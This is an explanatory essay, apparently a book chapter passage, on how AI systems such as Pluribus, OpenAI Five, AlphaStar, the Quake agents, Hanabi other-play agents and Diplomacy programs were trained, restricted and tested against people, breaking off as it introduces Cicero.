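Poker has few kinds of action, and the many possible raises differ only in size, so raising to $200 or $201 has nearly the same effect. Hands are also short, and Pluribus could search to the end of the hand from the third round of betting onwards. In Pluribus's games, every player started each hand with $10,000, so losses didn't reduce a player's chips in the next hand.

The hidden information is also small. Each opponent holds one of at most 1,326 pairs of cards, so Pluribus could track a probability for each possible pair. Doing the same for every possible state of an army hidden by the fog of war in StarCraft II would be infeasible.

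Good players fold most hands early, which often leaves only two or three in the pot. This may help to explain why methods designed for two players work so well. MacQueen and Wright prove that self-play is safe in games that nearly break down into separate two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players, provided that equilibria of the whole game are also nearly equilibria between each pair. For n players, a strategy learned by self-play then loses at most

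$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

compared with its result in training. Here δ measures how far the game is from breaking down into pairs, and γ measures how much a player could still gain within one pair. They suspect that strong players of Texas hold'em stay in a part of the game where both numbers are small.

Hold'em is too large to check directly, so they tested three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. Among strategies learned by self-play, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004. Both were much higher in a toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where partners depend on shared conventions. The poker test compared strategies from separate runs of the same learning method, so it does not cover opponents who set out to do harm.

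Finally, poker gives players little opportunity to form alliances. Its rules forbid collusion, and Brown and Sandholm also told the professionals not to team up. The five copies of Pluribus in the second experiment could not collude either, because none had information about who its opponents were.

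## What OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the Quake agents left out of their games

Poker is small enough that Pluribus could play it under its ordinary rules. Researchers who took on Dota 2, StarCraft II and the shooter Quake III in 2018 and 2019 changed the games, or the way their programs connected to them. These changes are domain constraints, restrictions that designers place on a game or its interface so that a program can learn it. Some apply to everyone in the match, such as a reduced choice of characters, which limits the human players too. Others apply only to the program, which may receive a list of numbers instead of a picture, and people then argue about whether the match was fair.

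### How OpenAI Five trained

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 almost entirely by self-play, in a training run from June 2018 to April 2019. In 80% of its games the current version played against itself, and in the rest against older versions. Berner and colleagues used human games only to find out which items people usually buy, so that they could vary the heroes' equipment during training.

The program earned points for gold and kills as well as for winning, so the designers had to decide who on a team of five should get the points. They used a setting called team spirit, τ (tau):

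$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned by itself, ρ̄ is the team's average, and rᵢ is the reward that hero receives in training. If one hero earns 10 points and the others none, the average is 2. At τ = 0.3, that hero receives 7.6 and each teammate 0.6. At τ = 1, all five receive 2. Low values of τ worked better early in training, when each hero needed a clear signal about its own fighting. The researchers later raised it to 1.

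The designers also changed the training to correct the program's bad habits. It learned early to avoid Roshan, a powerful creature that it could not yet beat, and would not have returned to try again later. Berner and colleagues therefore randomised Roshan's health in each training game, so that the creature was sometimes weak. They also penalised heroes for leaving assigned parts of the map, because all five tended to move around together, but a later experiment suggested that this penalty made little difference.

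Updating OpenAI Five's network during training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 6.7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. This accounted for about 30% of the training cost in dollars. Most of the rest went to running the games and the network as it played them.

Dota 2's developer, Valve, kept changing the game during these ten months, and the researchers kept changing the program. Retraining from scratch each time would have taken too much computation, so they developed a method they called surgery. When they added a new input, they set its weights to zero, and the enlarged network then played exactly as before until training changed those weights. They performed more than twenty surgeries. After the match against the world champions, they trained another program from scratch on the final setup. It trained for two months, used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five, and won more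 than 98% of its games against it.

### A smaller version of Dota 2

In OpenAI Five's matches, both teams chose from 17 of the normal game's 117 heroes. The designers also removed four items, including Manta Style and the Illusion Rune, that let a player temporarily control several units, because supporting them would have made the software more complicated.

People wrote fixed rules that determined which items OpenAI Five bought, which of a hero's abilities it improved, which items it kept ready for use, and what it did with the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop.

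A separate program chose OpenAI Five's heroes. Berner and colleagues calculated OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning for all 4,900,896 ways to form two teams from 17 heroes, then ran a minimax search over the draft. With 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways, too many to evaluate one by one. The restricted list may also have helped OpenAI Five directly, since it had practised only with those heroes, while its opponents were used to a much larger choice. In the first game against the world champions, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the champions' first pick.

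OpenAI Five received all its numerical data about the game at once, at every step, whereas a human player has to click through units and menus to find the same facts. It reacted to new events in 167 to 267 milliseconds, averaging 217. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests, and note that people are probably slower in a real match. Writing about an earlier OpenAI program in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) argued that actions per minute matter little in Dota 2 because a player controls just one character. Slower reactions do not remove the two advantages he credited to computers, which were precise movement and knowing everyone's health down to a single point.

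On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to see whether creative opponents could find a consistent weakness. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, some straight after the draft. Excluding those games, OpenAI Five won 99.0%.

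Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games between them. That is a very small share of the teams that played, and the test shows that OpenAI Five was hard to beat for strangers who played it two or three times each. But the teams had only four days to study it, and nobody trained a program to attack it the way Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

### How AlphaStar trained

AlphaStar relied much more on people. StarCraft II has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. Vinyals and colleagues began by training one network per race to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games from players ranked in the top 22%. These networks ranked above 84% of players before any reinforcement learning.

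Reinforcement learning penalized AlphaStar for moving too far from human-like play. In some games, it also received extra rewards for following a build order from a human game, meaning the first 20 buildings and units the player made. A smaller experiment, with one map, one race and a shorter training run, measured how much these two methods helped. On its rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the easiest built-in opponent 418 and the strong "elite" one 603.

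| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games to learn from, AlphaStar never beat the easiest built-in opponent. More training might have changed that, but nobody has shown that it would.

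The next stage was a league of programs that trained against one another for 44 days. It had twelve learners, four for each race:

- One main agent, which tried to beat every other member of the league.
- One main exploiter, which looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- Two league exploiters, which looked for strategies that nobody in the league could handle.

The system periodically added frozen copies of the learners to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. An exploiter did not have to become a good all-round player. Once a main exploiter won more than 70% of its games against the main agents, or reached its time limit, the system added a copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to the version trained by imitation.

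A main agent spent about half its games on frozen opponents, and it met the difficult ones most often. The chance that agent A would face opponent B was

$$P(B) = \frac{\left(1 - w_B\right)^k}{\sum_C \left(1 - w_C\right)^k}$$

where w is the share of games A wins against an opponent, C runs through all the candidates, and k sets how strongly the choice favours hard ones. Suppose A wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents. With k = 2, it plays 1% of these games against the easiest, 28% against the middle one and 71% against the hardest. An average over all opponents could hide a single strategy that beats A every time, but this rule keeps bringing that strategy back. In the smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

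### The dispute over the camera and speed

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind presented the games in January 2019. A new version then lost another game to MaNa.

The ten winning programs received information about all visible units on the map at once. A human sees only the part of the map under the camera, plus a small overview, and has to decide where to look. The program that lost also had to use a camera. In the comments on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), on a StarCraft fan site, one reader suggested a more accurate headline, "Raw interface AI goes 10-0, camera interface AI goes 0-1". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* made the same objection.

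DeepMind argued that AlphaStar did not win through speed. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than the professionals. According to Packt's *Google DeepMind's AI AlphaStar beats StarCraft II pros TLO and MaNa*, it also shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like its opponents. But short bursts in the middle of a fight, where extra speed is most useful, barely show up in an average, and one lost game is too little evidence to measure how much difference the camera made.

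DeepMind changed the conditions before testing AlphaStar on the official online ladder later in 2019.

| | Exhibition | Ladder test |
|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units at once | Full detail only under a movable camera |
| Action limit | Looser | 22 actions in any five seconds |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, with a separate network for each |
| Maps | One | Four of the seven in use |
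| Opponents | Two professionals, TLO with a race he did not normally play | Ladder players who did not know the account was AlphaStar's |
| Result | 10–0, then 0–1 with a camera | 61 wins in 90 games by the final version |

AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These are more informative than its number of wins because the ladder matches players of similar strength. They put AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server, but not above the best professionals. To check their rating calculation, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's recent games and got 6,334, slightly higher than AlphaStar's best rating.

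Using the camera lowered an imitator's win rate against the elite built-in opponent from 96% to 87%. Removing the speed limit during reinforcement learning lowered the program's rating in the smaller experiment from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that the faster program spent its training perfecting small fights instead of learning new strategies. Speed might still help against people, since the opponents in that test were other programs that could also act fast.

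On the ladder, AlphaStar averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than its human opponents, for example 187 against 165 with Protoss. Its peak rate was much lower than theirs, at 587 against 1,814. Vinyals and colleagues warn that even these figures are hard to compare, because a computer can take a different, precise action at every step.

AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It read a list of units instead of a picture, and the list included facts that people have to remember or work out, such as when a visible enemy can next attack. It could also select any of its units anywhere on the map. TLO, who knew the game well enough to judge, thought the result felt "very fair", but he had also advised the project and co-written the paper. Vinyals and colleagues concede that there is no accepted definition of fairness for such matches.

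DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the system as the first to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". This is nearly right about the rules, because AlphaStar's opponents played normal one-on-one StarCraft II. But the test was limited, because players did not know whom they were facing and so could not study AlphaStar between games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well it would hold up under repeated play. Pluribus, by comparison, faced the same professionals for days. In comments DeepMind published with the results, MaNa wrote that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

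### Capture the flag in Quake III

The agents in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) received input closer to what a human player sees than OpenAI Five or AlphaStar did. They played capture the flag in a research version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two players try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to base and makes them drop the flag.

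The agents learned without human games. Thirty trained at the same time for about 450,000 games, with teammates and opponents of similar skill from the same group. They learned nothing when rewarded only for winning, because that reward came after thousands of actions. The game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, and each agent had its own table of how much each kind was worth. Reinforcement learning improved each agent's play according to its table, while a slower process improved the tables. The system regularly compared pairs of agents, and if one was clearly weaker, the system replaced its network and table with copies of the other's and tried small random changes to the values. Over time, the tables gave less value to picking up a flag and more to tagging an opponent.

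The game was small compared with Dota 2 or StarCraft II. A match lasted five minutes, and players had no choice of weapon because they all carried the same gadget. The agents received a colour image of 84 × 84 pixels and, 15 times a second, chose one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. But the positions of the walls, bases and flags changed with every match, so the agents could not memorise a map.

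The designers chose the size of the picture, but the agents learned what to remember from it. For instance, the researchers found a single unit in one network that was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag, although nobody had trained the network to represent this.

A tournament randomly mixed 40 experienced human players with agents, as both teammates and opponents. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had an estimated 5% chance of winning.

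Speed was again part of the explanation. On average, the agents tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after it came into view, and people took 559. The agents hit 80% of the time and people 48%. When Jaderberg and colleagues made the agents miss as often as people, the agents won less often than before but still more often than people. In a later test, the researchers added a quarter-second delay, and the best human players still won only about 21% of the time, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The interface handicapped the agents at long distances. They made only 0.5% of their tags from far away, compared with 17% for people, perhaps because the agents' picture of the game was so coarse.

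Two professional game testers also tried to find a weakness by playing as a team against the same pair of agents on one complicated map. After six hours they were winning consistently. They had mapped the agents' usual routes and told each other how to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6%.

This result is good evidence that the agents could cope with new maps. It also suggests that the changing maps protected them from human players who would otherwise have learned their habits. Multiplayer shooters usually reuse the same maps for months or years, which gives players enough time to do so.

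### A one-person project for Warcraft III

The need for huge computing resources looks less certain in 2026. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports on an agent for the strategy game Warcraft III that a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented on 18 October. The agent trained on one desktop computer and won 90% of its games against the game's "insane" built-in AI, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate.

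Like OpenAI Five, the agent reads numbers, such as the units' positions and health, instead of a picture. During training, the system kept changing the built-in AI's income so that the agent won about half of its games. If the opponent is too weak or too strong, most games end the same way and the agent learns little from them.

Voss calls the method self-play, but the adjustable income means that at least part of the training was against the same built-in AI later used as the test. Littman's grid-soccer program did very well against its training opponent but badly against others. The built-in AI has large material advantages, but it does not adapt its plans to its opponent. Beating it is an impressive result for one person with one computer, but a much weaker test than playing on a ladder of human players.

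### Sorting the restrictions

The constraints fall into seven groups. The table leaves out the Warcraft III agent, whose known constraints are numerical input and a built-in opponent.

| Kind | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | AlphaStar, ladder test | Quake agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 17 of 117 heroes, four items removed | One-on-one games, four of seven maps | One mode, one gadget, teams of two |
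| Information | Numbers, complete at every step | Numbers, full detail only under the camera | Small colour picture and game points |
| Controls | Scripts for items, abilities and courier, separate program for the draft | Direct commands, can select units anywhere | 540 simplified gamepad actions |
| Speed | Reacts in 167 to 267 ms | 22 actions per five seconds, delay of about 110 ms | 15 actions per second, no cap on accuracy |
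| Human data | Statistics on item purchases | 971,000 games | None |
| Opponents in the test | World champions, then the public for four days | Ladder players who could not identify it | 40 players and two professional testers |
| Game version | Current version, after repeated surgery | Current version, without the newer maps | Research version |

The table includes human data because relying on it limits where a method can be used, although it does not restrict the game itself as a shorter list of heroes does. Vinyals and colleagues note that their approach works only for games with a large supply of human recordings. A new game has no such recordings, so the approach could not be used on it.

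The three systems made different trade-offs, and none combined all of their strengths. The Quake agents worked from screen images and learned without data from human games, but they played the smallest game. AlphaStar played the most complete version of its game but needed by far the most human data. OpenAI Five used almost no human data and played very long games, but people made many of its decisions in advance.

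### Can AI "master any game"?

Moufarek and Bolton write that AI could master any game, "given a clear objective and enough training". They are introducing a newer project rather than making a precise claim, but the idea is worth testing because many people have drawn the same conclusion from these results.

A clear objective was not always enough. The Quake agents learned nothing from wins and losses alone, and their designers had to give them a way to develop intermediate rewards. OpenAI Five's designers wrote such rewards by hand, although their small experiment without them showed that rewarding only wins can be enough if training is long. But when a program fails, one can always say that it needed more training. AlphaStar's rating of 149 without human games may reflect too little training or a method that would never have worked, and the experiment does not show which.

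OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, but at a reduced version of the game. AlphaStar played nearly the full game of StarCraft II at the level of a strong professional, but did not master it as AlphaGo mastered Go.

Berner and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion from their own work. They suggest that their methods can solve any zero-sum game between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. This is still a hypothesis, and it does not cover games with shifting alliances or worlds such as EVE Online, where thousands of people share a single running copy.

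Defenders of the broader claim can reply that most restrictions were engineering choices, and that the researchers removed many of them once they had time. OpenAI Five's matches support this.

| Date | Opponent | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides, several couriers, no invisibility |
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 | Several couriers, heroes drafted in the two wins and picked by the audience in the loss |
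| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Drafted heroes, several couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Two professional teams | 0–2 | One courier, preset heroes |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Drafted heroes |
| April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Drafted heroes |

In December 2018, the designers also let the program decide when to pay for a dead hero's immediate return, which a script had previously decided. They introduced this in a growing share of the training games, because an abrupt change had made the program relearn much of its strategy. Berner and colleagues say they saw no reason to remove the remaining scripts once the program was superhuman.

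When OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent with 80 heroes instead of 17, early progress was only about 20% slower. Other projects also relaxed their early restrictions. AlphaStar went from playing one race to playing all three, and it began using a camera view. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, 2019) reports that the Quake methods later worked in the full game of Quake III Arena.

The dependence on human data has also weakened in at least one game, Generals.io, a small online strategy game with hidden information. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* describes an early learning agent that started by imitating people. Straka and Schmid later dropped the imitation, the hand-made intermediate rewards and the population of opponents in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent trained on a modest budget and reached first place on a one-on-one leaderboard of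 more than 5,000 players. So some of the methods that earlier projects relied on are unnecessary, at least in a game of this size.

One objection is that removing restrictions one at a time, in different systems, does not show that a single system could play without any of them. None of these agents played its whole game from the screen, with every character and mode, without scripts or human data, and against people who had time to study it. The test with 80 heroes covered only early training, and its evaluation games used five heroes. Berner and colleagues say the slowdown might get worse later in training.

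Restoring a part of the game that was left out can also cause unexpected problems. When Berner and colleagues trained their second Dota 2 program from scratch, a single item, the Divine Rapier, made its play worse. The item drops to the ground when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. The researchers suspect that this made rewards too erratic for the program to learn good value estimates. OpenAI Five had coped with the item, perhaps because it encountered the Rapier later in training, after its heroes had begun to share all their rewards.

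The reply is convincing for most individual restrictions, which were often matters of cost and convenience. The list of 17 heroes, for example, is not evidence of a limit on what reinforcement learning can do. But extending the reply to all the restrictions together is an extrapolation. AlphaStar comes closest to answering the objection, and its remaining gaps are fairly small if one accepts numerical input and human recordings as fair.

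But the successes also depended on people who kept adapting the systems to their games by choosing the inputs, writing the scripts, setting the rewards and modifying the network when the game changed. A few weeks before AlphaStar's ladder test, Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, replaced some of the maps. Vinyals and colleagues did not retrain the program, so it played only on the four maps it had trained on.

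## Playing with and against people rather than copies of itself

People's mistakes help a program that plays against them, but hurt both players when the program is their partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program makes the move that guarantees it at least 3 points. The human replies badly, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program makes the move that leads to 8 points if the human replies sensibly. The human doesn't, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

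Some programs from the previous section also did well as teammates. Mixed pairs of people and agents won at Quake, and people have played alongside OpenAI Five. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a strong program can improve a team's results through its own skill, without coordinating. To measure coordination, researchers therefore use games that reward players for fitting their actions together.

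### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards from a 50-card deck, which has five colours with cards numbered 1 to 5 in each. The team builds a pile in each colour in ascending order and scores a point for every card added, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team starts with eight hint tokens and loses after misplaying three cards.

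Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meaning through conventions, which are shared ways of acting that work only because partners expect them. Programs also invent conventions, including some that no person would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to say "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that its newest card was playable.

A private code of this kind works very well between copies of one program. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 programs with SAD, a leading self-play method. A program averaged 23.97 points when paired with its own copy, but 2.52 when paired with one of the other eleven. In one such mixed pair, a program used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already reported scores barely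 above zero for mixed pairs of learning agents.

For comparison, pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). That figure may be unreliable, because people often abandon online games once a perfect score is no longer possible, as *The Hanabi Challenge* notes.

Longer self-play does not solve the problem of cooperating with strangers. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. In a competitive game, each copy gains by finding the other's weaknesses, so both keep meeting new situations. In a cooperative game, once two copies share a convention, neither gains by trying a different one alone, so they meet fewer and fewer new situations. Their convention is one equilibrium among many, and a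 stranger may have settled on another.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game about levers. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies in self-play will agree on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But nothing distinguishes the nine from one another, so two strangers who each pick one of them will match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Strangers should therefore pick the 0.9 lever because it is the only one of its kind, though copies in self-play never do.

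Other-play trains a program to find choices like this. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint return J. Other-play looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[\, J\left(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\right) \right]$$

where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged and φ is one of them, drawn at random. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 relabellings. During training, each player sees the colours shuffled in its own way, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A code that depends on the word "red" then fails most of the time, and the program learns to use hints in ways that survive the shuffling. Pluribus exploited a similar symmetry between card suits to make poker smaller. In other-play the symmetry serves to identify agreements that strangers cannot be expected to share.

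The table gives average scores for four training methods. "Card prediction" is an extra task in which the network learns to predict whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | With its own copy | With others trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

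The scores with copies are nearly identical, so anyone who looked only at those would have thought the four methods equally good.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the best other-play program and one with a self-play program. People averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play program and 85% with the self-play program. On identical decks, the other-play program did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three, a clear advantage for a small test. The self-play program had scored 20.99 with independently trained programs of its own type, so its score with unfamiliar programs was a poor predictor of its score with people.

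Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One of the programs learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not remove that convention, which would still baffle a newcomer. Other-play also requires the designers to know the game's symmetries in advance.

### Learning from people in Overcooked

Another remedy is to train with a model of how people play. Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both players can see everything, so the hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

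The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to imitate the players. They used half of the recordings to build a model to train with and the other half to build a separate model for testing. They then trained a program that began with self-play and gradually switched to the first model as its partner. The programs they compared it with trained only with copies of themselves or in a population of three agents.

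Sixty people then played, each with one type of program in all five kitchens. The program that had trained with the human model scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about as well as the better rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which, for instance, people did nothing or deliberately got in the program's way to see what would happen. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

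The self-play programs' mistakes were easy to see. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they stuck to one direction and kept bumping into people going the other way until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the program used only the upper pot and waited for the human to serve from it while the human filled the lower one. People learned to work around these habits, which may explain why the self-play programs did less badly with people than with the simulated human.

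A model of human play also has limits. It was poor in two of the five kitchens, where the program trained with it gained least. Unlike people, it did not learn during a game. When Carroll and colleagues used the model to plan ahead rather than for training, the planner got stuck in loops whenever its partner differed from the model.

### Training with varied partners

If no human recordings exist, researchers can give the program many artificial partners. Fictitious co-play, a common version of this idea, trains several self-play programs from different random starting points and saves copies at various stages, so that the collection includes beginners as well as experts. A new program then learns to do well with all of them:

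$$J(\pi_C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim P}\left[\, S(\pi_i, \pi_C) \right]$$

Here P is the collection of partners, π_C is the program being trained, and S is the score it achieves with partner π_i. A program trained with some partners who go clockwise and others who go anticlockwise can score higher by observing which way its current partner is going.

The result depends on which partners are in the collection. All of them learned to maximise the same score, while a person may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. A program trained by fictitious co-play ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes including partners with such preferences, even when those preferences lower the score.

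Designers can also search deliberately for different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a partner called CoMeDi this way and tested it with people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only program tested that did better with users than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Of 5,000 situations it encountered with users, 2,349 clearly matched one particular convention.

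In Hanabi, however, training with a variety of partners was not enough. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents together, and those agents still scored poorly with agents from outside the population.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy combines these problems with competition. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. An attack usually needs support, so players must cooperate with rivals to make progress, even though only one can win outright.

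Each unit has about 26 possible orders, and a player may have 17 units, so a single turn often offers more than 10²⁰ actions. If nobody wins, a common scoring rule gives player i the share

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where C is a player's number of centres. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59%, 33% and 8%. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

Early learning agents for Diplomacy relied on human games. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presented DipNet, which learned by imitating players in more than 150,000 games. In no-press games, players cannot send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

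Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA entirely by self-play, without any human games. On each turn, one network generates a limited number of promising actions for every player, a second estimates the value of the resulting positions, and the program calculates an approximate equilibrium over those actions. It also tries small changes to the actions to find good ones the first network did not generate.

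DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and the huge number of possible actions. Top human players of this version could practise against the program as much as they liked. In 26 official games, DORA averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck, and it won all 13 of its games as Austria. A program trained to beat DORA won 86% to 91% of its games, depending on the version of DORA, so DORA has a weakness similar to the one Wang and colleagues found in KataGo. Still, self-play from scratch had produced a superhuman player despite the size of the action space.

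In the seven-player game, the same method gave very different results. SearchBot, one of the opponents in the table, looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. The "human-start" agent first imitated people and then improved through a version of DORA's self-play.

| One player | Six others | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
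| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below an equal share among agents that play like people. SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs, so weakness alone does not explain DORA's low score. Even a second DORA, trained the same way from a different random start, did worse than the copies of the first when it played among them.

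Bakhtin and colleagues believe that each training run settled into its own equilibrium. Suppose two players want to attack a third. The attack works if either one leads and the other supports, but fails if both lead or both support. A game of Diplomacy contains many such choices, and players that have trained together develop their own way of making them. The two-player version has no potential allies, so DORA did not face this coordination problem there.

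### Keeping a policy close to human play

Starting from human games helps, but self-play can gradually replace human habits with private ones. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore keep a penalty in place throughout training and play. They first train an anchor policy, τ, to imitate human games. Each player's objective then becomes

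$$\tilde{u}(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first term, u, is the expected score. The second measures how far the policy π departs from the human one, and it is zero when they are the same. The number λ sets how much that distance matters. If Q(a) is the expected score of action a, the best policy under this objective is

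$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and the expected scores are 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. With λ at 0.1, the policy plays B 15% of the time, close to what people do. With λ at 0.01, it plays B 94% of the time. A move that people never make has zero probability at any λ.

One value of λ cannot describe everyone, since some people follow habit and others calculate carefully. The finished agent, Diplodocus, therefore assumes during its search that each player's λ may be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001, so it plays almost entirely for the score while expecting the others to play like people of varying strength. AlphaStar had a similar penalty, mainly to help it find good strategies, whereas Diplodocus also uses the human policy to predict the other players' moves.

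An apparently simpler approach is to train an agent to play the best possible reply to the imitation model. Bakhtin and colleagues built one, BRBot, for comparison. The imitation model blunders more often than good players do, so BRBot learns a strategy that depends on mistakes strong opponents won't make.

They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one agent, and each of the four agents played 50 games. The players were anonymous and knew that one of them was an agent, but not which one. They had five minutes per turn. The organisers paid them by the hour, so nobody could earn more by colluding.

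| Player | Average score | Games | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 | 1 |
| Best-rated human | 25% ± 6% | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 people and agents with at least five games, and the margins are one standard error. "High" and "Low" refer to the values of λ used in training. DORA had beaten the best people at the two-player game, but here it scored slightly less than an equal share. The margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus plays better than the best humans, or even than BRBot, although it clearly beat BRBot in separate tests among agents. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

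Three expert players later reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each named one of the two Diplodocus agents as the strongest, and each picked a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

### Cicero and the question of deception

No-press games leave out private negotiation, which many players consider central to Diplomacy. Meta's Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), played the full game. A planning module related to the one in Diplodocus predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversation so far, then chooses Cicero's own. A language model trained on messages from online Diplomacy games writes messages to fit the planned moves. Filters discard messages that make no sense or would damage Cicero's position.

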